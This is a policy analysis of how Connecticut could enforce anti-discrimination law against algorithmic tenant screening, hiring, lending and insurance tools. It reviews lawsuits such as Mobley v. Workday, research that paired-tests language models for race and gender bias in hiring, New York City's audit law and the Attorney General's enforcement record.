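The largest case is against Workday, which sells software that employers use to receive and sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used the software and was not hired for any. Some rejections came immediately or in the middle of the night, so he inferred that a program had made them, according to HR Dive. He sued Workday, not the employers, in February 2023.

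Federal job discrimination laws mostly apply to employers, and Workday was not Mobley's prospective employer. Mobley argued that Workday was the employers' agent because they had handed it part of their hiring. The court accepted this as a possible basis for liability because an agent can count as an "employer" under all three federal statutes in the case, according to the law firm Maynard Nexsen. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the disparate impact claims proceed on that theory but dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination, Labor and Employment Law Insights (2025) reports. She also dismissed a claim that Workday had aided and abetted discrimination under California law.

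The agency theory avoids some of the difficulty that defeated Arroyo. A court that sees the developer as only a supplier will look for a separate decision by the landlord or employer. But if the developer screens applicants on the employer's behalf, that screening is part of the hiring decision. Mobley still has to prove that Workday's software did screen applicants for employers, and Workday says its customers "maintain full control of their hiring processes".

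In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to go forward as a collective action, which people over 40 can choose to join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that Workday could later present evidence that these people were not in similar situations. Workday had warned that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice".

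The main developments of 2026 were these:

- **March:** Lin ruled that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination act. Workday had pointed to decisions by two federal appeals courts that only people who already have a job can do so, according to HR Dive.
- **June:** She let claims under California's discrimination law proceed even for applicants who live elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools in California. Under that law Workday can be directly liable for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customers are liable, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*.
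- **July:** Lin refused to let Workday appeal the March ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The disagreement among courts over age claims by applicants therefore remains.
- **November:** Workday asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to reject nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability claims.

Workday's November filings resemble CoreLogic's defense. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The dispute is about three features. One compares résumés with job postings, another measures how well an application fits an opening, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that two companies built the features using different data, and that each customer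 decides whether to turn them on and how to configure them.

If Lin agrees that the customers' settings differ too much, Mobley could still pursue his own claim, but thousands of others would have to sue separately or give up. That would be a serious loss even if the agency theory survived, because few rejected applicants could afford to hire their own experts to examine Workday's software.

The agency theory would fit Connecticut law well. The ban in the state's employment statute expressly covers "the employer's agent", so the Office would not have to argue that a developer is an employer. The state's rule against aiding and abetting looks less promising after Lin dismissed the claim under California's version, although a Connecticut court could interpret its own statute differently.

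### Insurance claims and student loans

In *Huskey v. State Farm*, filed in Illinois in 2022, two Black homeowners sued the insurer over algorithms it used in its own business. They alleged that the software flagged Black customers' claims for extra scrutiny more often than white customers' claims. *State Farm Algorithm Bias Lawsuit*, a summary by the homeowners' lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, says the extra scrutiny violates the Fair Housing Act.

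Judge Virginia Kendall let part of the case continue in September 2023. She found a plausible connection between State Farm's policy and the racial disparities, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Farm Must Face Race Discrimination Suit Over Algorithms* (2023). She dismissed other housing claims because the homeowners had not explained how discrimination damaged their property. The ruling appears to be the most important in the case so far, but it leaves open whether State Farm's software produced the disparities.

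The Massachusetts case against the student lender Earnest also concerned a company's own decisions. The state objected to Earnest's use of default rates at applicants' colleges and to a rule that automatically rejected applicants who were not citizens or permanent residents. It also alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact and had given some applicants inaccurate reasons for their rejection.

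The $2.5 million settlement took the form of an assurance of discontinuance, which Connecticut's section 3-129g also allows. Massachusetts had published its advisory on AI and existing law 15 months earlier. The case is the closest precedent for what Tong might do next, because a state attorney general without an AI statute issued a general warning, then investigated a lender and made it change its models.

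The $2.5 million Massachusetts settlement is a precedent for enforcement but not a legal precedent, so another lender can still argue that the state was wrong. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because settling costs less than years of litigation and bad publicity.

### What a claimant has to count

Mobley's 100 rejections do not show that Workday's software passes older or Black applicants at a lower rate than others. To belong to the age collective, applicants must also have been "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" by the software, and Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who brought the case.

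Plaintiffs who do not yet have access to a company's data can sometimes rely on outside evidence. The State Farm homeowners used a survey of about 800 of the insurer's customers in the Midwest, in which Black customers were more likely to report having to submit extra paperwork. The survey was enough to start the case but would probably not be enough to win it, because it cannot show whether the requests for paperwork came from an algorithm or an employee.

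Arroyo's disability claim failed before trial because her evidence was insufficient. She argued that CoreLogic's demand for a power of attorney harmed disabled people, who were 11 percent of Connecticut's population but 100 percent of those affected. That 100 percent was one person, since CoreLogic had no record of any other request from a conservator, the court-appointed guardian of an adult's affairs. The Second Circuit would not infer a pattern from a single case.

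The race claim could have rested on much better data. CoreLogic regularly gave WinnResidential statistics on its screening. In 2018, CrimSAFE found disqualifying records in 762 searches, or 2.2 percent of applicants, which implies roughly 35,000 applicants that year. An expert would need to break both figures down by race to test for disparate impact. Arroyo lost on causation, so neither court decided whether her statistics on race were good enough.

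Courts also disagree about how firmly the statistics must be tied to the defendant's policy. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court called for "robust causality", which several appeals courts treat as a stricter test. The Second Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in Connecticut, held in a 2025 mortgage case that jury instructions do not need to include those words, although a lender is not liable for disparities it did not cause. According to Orrick's *U.S. Supreme Court denies certiorari in discrimination case* (2026), the petitioner argued that the Second Circuit was letting disparate impact claims proceed too easily. The Supreme Court declined to review the case on January 12, 2026, which leaves the Second Circuit's approach in place without endorsing it.

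### Whether accuracy is a defense

CoreLogic's report correctly listed Mikhail's shoplifting charge, but that does not mean he would have been a bad tenant. Twenty-two days before the rejection, federal housing officials had advised landlords that they could not justify excluding people merely because of arrests without convictions. CoreLogic emailed its customers about the advice and suggested that they consult their lawyers. Because Arroyo lost on causation, no court decided whether WinnResidential's policy was justified.

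A model can also accurately predict something that matters less than it seems to. Suppose the rent is $2,000 a month, and tenants with poor credit fail to pay 10 percent of what they owe while tenants with good credit fail to pay 5 percent. The landlord loses an average of $200 a month on each tenant in the first group and $100 on each in the second. If the government reliably pays $1,400 of the rent through a voucher, the tenant owes only $600. The average losses fall to $60 and $30, and the difference between the groups shrinks from $100 to $30. The credit data still predict missed payments just as well, but they are a much weaker reason to reject someone. This was the main complaint about SafeRent's score, and the case settled before the court ruled on it.

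Earnest could have made a stronger argument for accuracy. Graduates of colleges with high default rates may well be riskier borrowers on average. But using the college's rate penalizes an applicant for what other people did, and the applicant's own income and debts might predict repayment nearly as well with less effect on Black and Hispanic borrowers. Under the usual disparate impact test, a model's accuracy helps its user justify it, but the user must still consider such an alternative.

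Workday told HR Dive that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability". That is a good defense against a claim of disparate treatment but a poor one against a claim of disparate impact. In June, Lin allowed one applicant, who has asthma and has survived cancer, to argue that the software used signs such as medical leave as stand-ins for illness. This argument resembles the one about career breaks in the warehouse example. No court has decided whether Workday's software uses such signs, or whether they predict who will do a job well.

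### Connecticut's own statutes

Most of these rulings interpret federal law or the law of other states. Connecticut's statutes have had very little testing on algorithms.

| Connecticut law | What has happened in these cases |
|---|---|
| CUTPA | Arroyo's claim failed at trial in 2023, and she did not appeal that part |
| Housing discrimination law | The CHRO complaint against WinnResidential ended in a settlement |
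| Employment discrimination law | No ruling; Workday is the nearest comparison |
| Credit discrimination law | No ruling; Earnest is the nearest comparison |
| Insurance statutes | No ruling; State Farm is the nearest comparison |
| Section 3-129g | No ruling |

Arroyo lost her CUTPA claim on narrow grounds. By trial, her unfair practices claim rested only on the theory that CrimSAFE made housing unavailable, so the *Arroyo Decision* rejected it for the same reasons as the federal housing claim. Bryant did not decide whether a screening company violates CUTPA by misleading landlords about its product, or whether selling a biased score is unfair in itself. The Office could bring either claim without proving that the software caused a particular rejection.

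Of the untested laws, Section 3-129g may be the most useful against a developer because it includes the words "causes to be subjected". A developer would now cite the CoreLogic appeal. The Office could reply that a federal court's reading of the Fair Housing Act does not control the meaning of a state statute, but many Connecticut judges would probably find the federal court's reasoning about causation persuasive.

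The Office would have an easier case against a landlord like WinnResidential. The landlord chose the criteria and made the decision, so it could not use CoreLogic's defense. The Office would still have to prove disparate impact.

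## Whether violations can be found and pursued

The Office can subpoena a program's results, but it first needs a reason to investigate a particular business. That reason is often a complaint, and many people with grounds to complain don't know that a program rejected them.

### What a rejected applicant can see

Carmen Arroyo had the screening company's phone number, and Derek Mobley could point to the odd timing of his rejections. Many applicants have even less information, since a landlord or employer can send a form email or not reply. Public Act 26-15 will require notices to job applicants, but only from October 2027.

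Even applicants who know about a program see only their own result, so someone rejected in the warehouse example might think the rule on career breaks is harsh but fair.

Federal law makes many mortgage lenders report each applicant's race and the outcome of the application, and the government publishes the data. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) cites an analysis of these records by Martinez and Kirchner, who found large racial disparities in 2019 approvals even after accounting for applicants' finances. No comparable public database covers apartments or jobs.

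The same paper explores a possible substitute, pooling reports from people who believe a decision was unfair and looking for groups that are affected unusually often. The researchers tried this on the mortgage data, dividing applicants into 115 groups by gender, race and age. The Office already takes complaints online, so it could try something similar at little cost, but it would need many more complaints. It received almost 70 under the CTDPA in its latest reporting year, which would average less than one per group if spread over 115 groups.

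### Paired tests of language models

An outsider with no access to a company's results can still test for discrimination by submitting two applications that differ in only one trait. Fair housing enforcers have long used this method to catch agents who steer customers of different races toward different neighborhoods, as *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026) explains. They send agents pairs of buyers with similar backgrounds and needs and compare the recommendations. Researchers can run thousands of such comparisons on AI models.

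Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 language models 24,024 pairs of invented applicants for real entry-level jobs. The two applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The model had to act as a hiring manager and decide, yes or no, whether to offer a phone interview.

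GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, accepted only the applicant with the white name in 953 pairs and only the one with the Black name in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is a gap of 2.12 percentage points. In an earlier field experiment, researchers sent about 83,000 applications to large US companies and found a gap of 1.6 points.

None of the 13 newer models significantly favored white names. Nine favored Black names, although two of those results could be due to chance, given how many models the researchers tested. They also tested 13 of the models for gender bias. The table shows five of the models.

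| Model | Race gap, in percentage points | Gender gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 in favor of white names | 1.92 in favor of men |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 in favor of Black names | 2.12 in favor of women |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.67 in favor of Black names | 0.18 in favor of women |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | 5.80 in favor of women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

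A gap in either direction can be illegal, because Title VII also protects white applicants and men. Because the gaps vary between models, a result for one model is weak evidence about another, even from the same developer. Meta's smaller Llama model favored Black names by 3.01 points, the largest race gap in the study, while a larger Llama model had no clear gap.

Drawing conclusions about a particular employer is even harder, because employers write their own instructions, set their own cutoffs and may combine a model with other software. Gao and colleagues also turned off step-by-step reasoning in some models, which an employer might leave on. Names are also an imperfect signal of race, as *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) acknowledges of its own test of AI résumé screening. That test covered only three white-collar jobs.

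In lending, how much a model's decisions vary with an applicant's race seems to depend heavily on what other information it receives. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model reviewed mortgage applications that stated the applicant's race. When the model saw only race and a credit score, it treated Black and white applicants differently in 51 percent of cases. With more financial information, the figure fell to 23 percent. The lower figure is more relevant to real lenders, who know much more than a credit score. Even that figure may be too high for a lender that never tells the model an applicant's race.

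*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) avoids that problem by using names in 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications with identical finances. As its title suggests, paired tests have another weakness, because a model can treat both applicants alike and still have a bias that the test does not reveal.

### How a discriminatory program can pass

A paired test looks for disparate treatment. Suppose a tester sends the warehouse employer pairs of résumés that differ only in the name. The screener does not use names, so it gives both résumés the same score and passes the test. It would still reject far more of group B than of group A, mostly because of its rule on career breaks. A tester could find that rule by varying the career breaks, but only if they thought to try it, and they would still need data on real applicants to show which group the rule hurts.

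A company's internal data can reveal problems of this kind. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) examined about 80,000 personal loans using records from a large US online lender. The lender's model did not use race or gender, so changing only an applicant's gender would not have changed the result. But the researchers could see how the loans turned out, and they found that the model had overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated it for Black borrowers. As a result, men and Black borrowers got relatively favorable prices.

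That finding complicates the arguments on both sides of the debate over disparate impact. Removing race and gender from the model did not make it equally accurate for everyone, and the researchers found that putting them back would correct the errors. But a lender that did so would be using protected characteristics to set prices, which would expose it to a claim of disparate treatment.

Small gaps are also hard to detect from outside. If someone tested a real employer with 200 pairs of applications and its program behaved like GPT-3.5-turbo, the program would favor the white name in about 8 pairs and the Black name in about 4. A fair coin tossed 12 times gives a split at least that uneven about 39 percent of the time, so the result could easily be chance. With 1,000 pairs, the expected split would be about 40 to 18, which is unlikely to be chance, but most employers would notice 2,000 similar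 applications.

Tenant screening is probably the hardest to test in this way because the programs look up credit, eviction and criminal records. Invented applicants have no records, and no two real volunteers have the same ones. For most screening programs, the Office's power to demand the results is therefore more useful than any outside test.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City tried to make employers publish the comparison that applicants cannot see. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year, post the results and notify candidates, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The audit compares results by sex, race and ethnicity, so the warehouse employer would have had to publish its ratio of 0.6 if groups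 A and B differed by race, but not if they differed by age or disability.

Few employers seem to have posted anything. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues reported that student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that replace human judgment or "substantially assist" it, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools do. Outsiders therefore cannot tell an employer that ignores the law from one that has nothing to disclose, so no reliable count of compliance exists.

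New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law through June 2025 and published the results that December. The auditors called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticized how the city handled complaints and how accurately it checked compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had found one case of noncompliance among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found 17 possible cases among the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

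Those 17 were potential violations, and 32 companies are too few to estimate a citywide rate. The comparison is still damaging because both reviews covered the same companies. According to the comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Those employers were therefore harder to catch than ones that posted a flawed audit.

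The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. The New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees.

Cunningham and Witt (2026), lawyers who advise employers, describe the New York findings as "significant enforcement gaps". Connecticut could have the same problem when its own notice rules begin to apply. If an employer sends no notices, outsiders will not be able to tell whether it is breaking the rules or simply uses no covered tool. Connecticut's act does not require employers to report their tools to the state.

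### The Office's record on privacy

The Connecticut Office of the Attorney General's *CTDPA Enforcement Report* (2026), published three weeks before the memorandum, covers the Office's work in 2025. Many complaints came from residents who had tried and failed to use their rights, including the right to delete data.

| Activity | Amount |
|---|---|
| Complaints under the CTDPA | Almost 70, including 22 about companies or data that may be exempt |
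| Complaints about data breaches | Over 60 |
| Breach notifications from companies | Over 1,830 |
| Warning letters about late breach notices | 63 |
| Settlements under the CTDPA | 1 |

The only CTDPA settlement, with the ticket marketplace TicketNetwork, was for $85,000. The Office had told the company in November 2023 that its privacy notice was unreadable, left out important rights and contained tools that didn't work. The company had 60 days to fix the notice and took more than a year.

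The Office also describes five data breach settlements from 2025, which brought Connecticut about $770,000 in total. A benefits administrator and a pharmacy company made the largest payments, $200,000 each. None of the six settlements concerned a score, a ranking or an automated refusal.

Most of this work starts with something the Office can easily see, such as a breach that a company must report or a privacy notice that anyone can read. By the end of 2025, the Office had carried out five sweeps of privacy notices and several more of cookie banners that made refusing tracking harder than accepting it. The Office cannot check a tenant-screening program by visiting a website, as it can a privacy notice or cookie banner.

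The Office disclosed in February 2026 that it was also investigating messaging, gaming and chatbot companies over the safety of children and teenagers. It has since named some targets, including the game platform Roblox in May and the messaging app Kik in September. In October it disclosed an investigation of the chatbot company Character.AI, which had filed for bankruptcy. Tong later challenged a plan to auction the conversations of 21 million Character.AI users, according to Greenwich Free Press' *Attorney General Tong Challenges Plan to Auction off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats*. These cases involve AI and personal data, but they concern harm to users rather than decisions to reject people.

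The Privacy Section, which does much of this work, had nine members in February 2026, according to the Connecticut Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Releases Updated Report on Connecticut Data Privacy Act* (2026): six lawyers, an investigator, a paralegal and an administrative assistant. Reviewing 1,830 breach notifications in a year means handling about 35 a week. The section also advises Tong on federal health and children's privacy laws, comments on bills and takes part in multistate investigations. A statistical case about a screening program would compete with these duties for staff time, unless another section of the Office took it on.

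### The cases behind the memorandum's claim

In the memorandum, Tong says the Office is "at the forefront" of holding people accountable for harm, including harm they cause with algorithms. Most of the cases he cites are large multistate suits.

| Company | What the case is about | Outcome or latest major ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Features that addict children, and misleading claims about safety | Settlement of at least $12.19 billion in August 2026, subject to court approval |
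| Live Nation | Monopoly in live events and ticketing | Jury verdict for the states in April 2026 |
| Google | Monopoly in internet search | A federal judge ruled in August 2024 that Google had broken antitrust law |
| Apple | Monopoly in smartphones | A federal judge refused to dismiss the case in June 2025 |

Meta agreed to pay a multistate settlement over ten years. The total would rise to $17.1 billion if TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat accept comparable terms, and Connecticut would receive up to $265.4 million, according to Greenwich Free Press' *CT Attorney General Tong Announces Landmark $17.1 Billion Multistate Settlement with Meta*. Meta must also limit children's time on Instagram and Facebook and let parents turn off algorithmic feeds.

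Connecticut joined the federal government and 29 other attorneys general in suing Live Nation and its subsidiary Ticketmaster in May 2024, as CT News Junkie's *Tong Adds Connecticut to DOJ’s Antitrust Lawsuit Against Live Nation, Ticketmaster* (2024) reported. On April 15, 2026, a jury found that the companies had illegally eliminated competition and driven up costs, according to the Connecticut Office of the Attorney General's *2026 Press Releases* (2026). The judge still had to decide the remedies, and Tong told News 12 that the states wanted to break up the company.

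None of the four cases involves a decision on an individual's application. The Meta case comes closest to Tong's claim about algorithms, because Meta's software chooses what each child sees. But the states did not have to compare how the software treated different racial groups, which is the hard part of a disparate impact case.

The record shows that the Office can pursue a powerful company for years when other states share the work. Fifty-one attorneys general, for example, settled with Meta. Other states would probably not join a case against one Connecticut landlord over its screening program, and the Office would have to pay for its own experts.

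### What has happened since February 2026

The Connecticut Office of the Attorney General (2026) announced no case about AI that screens tenants, ranks job applicants, refuses loans or rejects insurance claims in its press releases from May 7 to June 10, August 6 to September 14, or September 24 to October 29. The Office could be investigating such uses confidentially, as it did at first with chatbot and gaming companies.

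The closest housing case is the antitrust suit against RealPage. On October 6, the Connecticut Office of the Attorney General (2026) announced that the court had refused to dismiss the suit, so the states can continue it despite RealPage's separate agreement with the Justice Department. But the suit is about how landlords set rents, and a tenant can pay an inflated rent even if no program has assessed them.

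The nearest example in insurance is a settlement with General Motors, which agreed to pay $220 million to about three dozen states over claims that it illegally sold data on the driving and locations of nearly 10.3 million people, according to Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims*. Some of the data reached insurers through data brokers. The settlement shows how privacy law can affect automated decisions indirectly, by restricting the data behind them, without states having to prove that an insurer's model was unfair to anyone.

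Tong has also tried to find out where companies use AI. In October he and the state's consumer counsel, Claire Coleman, asked Connecticut's utility regulator to review public utilities' use of AI and make them report all their AI systems, according to Greenwich Free Press' *AG Tong and Consumer Counsel Coleman Petition PURA for Probe of AI*. Such an inventory would help detect violations, but landlords and most employers have no equivalent regulator that could order one.

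The Office can move quickly when tenants can see what is wrong. On February 9, 2026, Tong announced a CUTPA investigation into deteriorating conditions at Concierge Apartments, a 544-unit complex in Rocky Hill. On February 26, the day after he issued the memorandum, the Connecticut Office of the Attorney General (2026) announced that the owner would provide up to $5.1 million in relief. Tenants knew about the problems before the investigation began, but applicants wrongly rejected by a program might never have learned of the error.

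### Whether warnings change conduct

Counting lawsuits may underestimate the Office's influence, because some companies may change their practices without being sued. A landlord, for example, might read the memorandum, test a screening program and drop a harmful rule without anyone outside the company hearing about it.

By the time it settled with TicketNetwork in July 2025, the attorney general's office had sent more than two dozen notices asking companies to fix possible violations in their privacy notices, according to Kelley Drye's *Connecticut AG Announces First Settlement Under the Connecticut Data Privacy Act* (2025). Only one had led to a settlement. Most of the other companies may have complied, though the office may also have lacked the time to pursue them. Even TicketNetwork fixed its notice before settling, though about 11 months after the deadline. Companies now have less room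 to delay because their right to a 60-day grace period ended on January 1, 2025, according to Mintz's *No More Warnings* (2025).

The evidence on data breaches is less encouraging. In 2024, the Office made two companies pay $15,000 each for reporting breaches years late, and promised to keep pressing companies to report on time. It still sent 63 letters about delays the following year. One health care company reported a January 2024 breach in April 2025, five months after the second of those settlements, and paid $105,000. The higher payment may deter delays better, but it is too early to tell.

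Businesses seem to be paying attention to the memorandum. Several law firms wrote about it for their clients, and DLA Piper used the New York audit to urge employers to prepare for stricter enforcement. This advice probably reaches national employers more reliably than small landlords, and it is not evidence that anyone has changed a program.

Developers can also change their products for reasons unrelated to enforcement. Gao and colleagues found a bias toward white names in the 2023 model but in none of the later models they tested. They suspect that changes in training explain the difference. Legal risk may have encouraged those changes, but the study was not designed to test this. Many of the later models also had a bias in the opposite direction.

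A warning about a privacy notice is also much easier to enforce than one about a screening program, because the Office can reread the notice 60 days later. Suppose testing and fixing a screening program would cost a landlord $10,000, and the landlord would pay $85,000, as TicketNetwork did, if the Office found a violation. A landlord who cared only about money would test and fix the program only if the chance of getting caught was above about 12 percent. Private lawsuits and bad publicity would lower that threshold, but a landlord has little reason to expect either if applicants do not know about the program.

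The Office could improve its chances of finding violations with a sweep like those it already uses for privacy notices. It could ask the state's largest landlords which screening programs they use, what share of applicants each program rejects, and whether anyone has compared the results by race. It could also demand any written assessments under the CTDPA. Landlords who had never tested their programs would have to say so, and the Office would no longer have to wait for a rejected tenant to guess what had happened.
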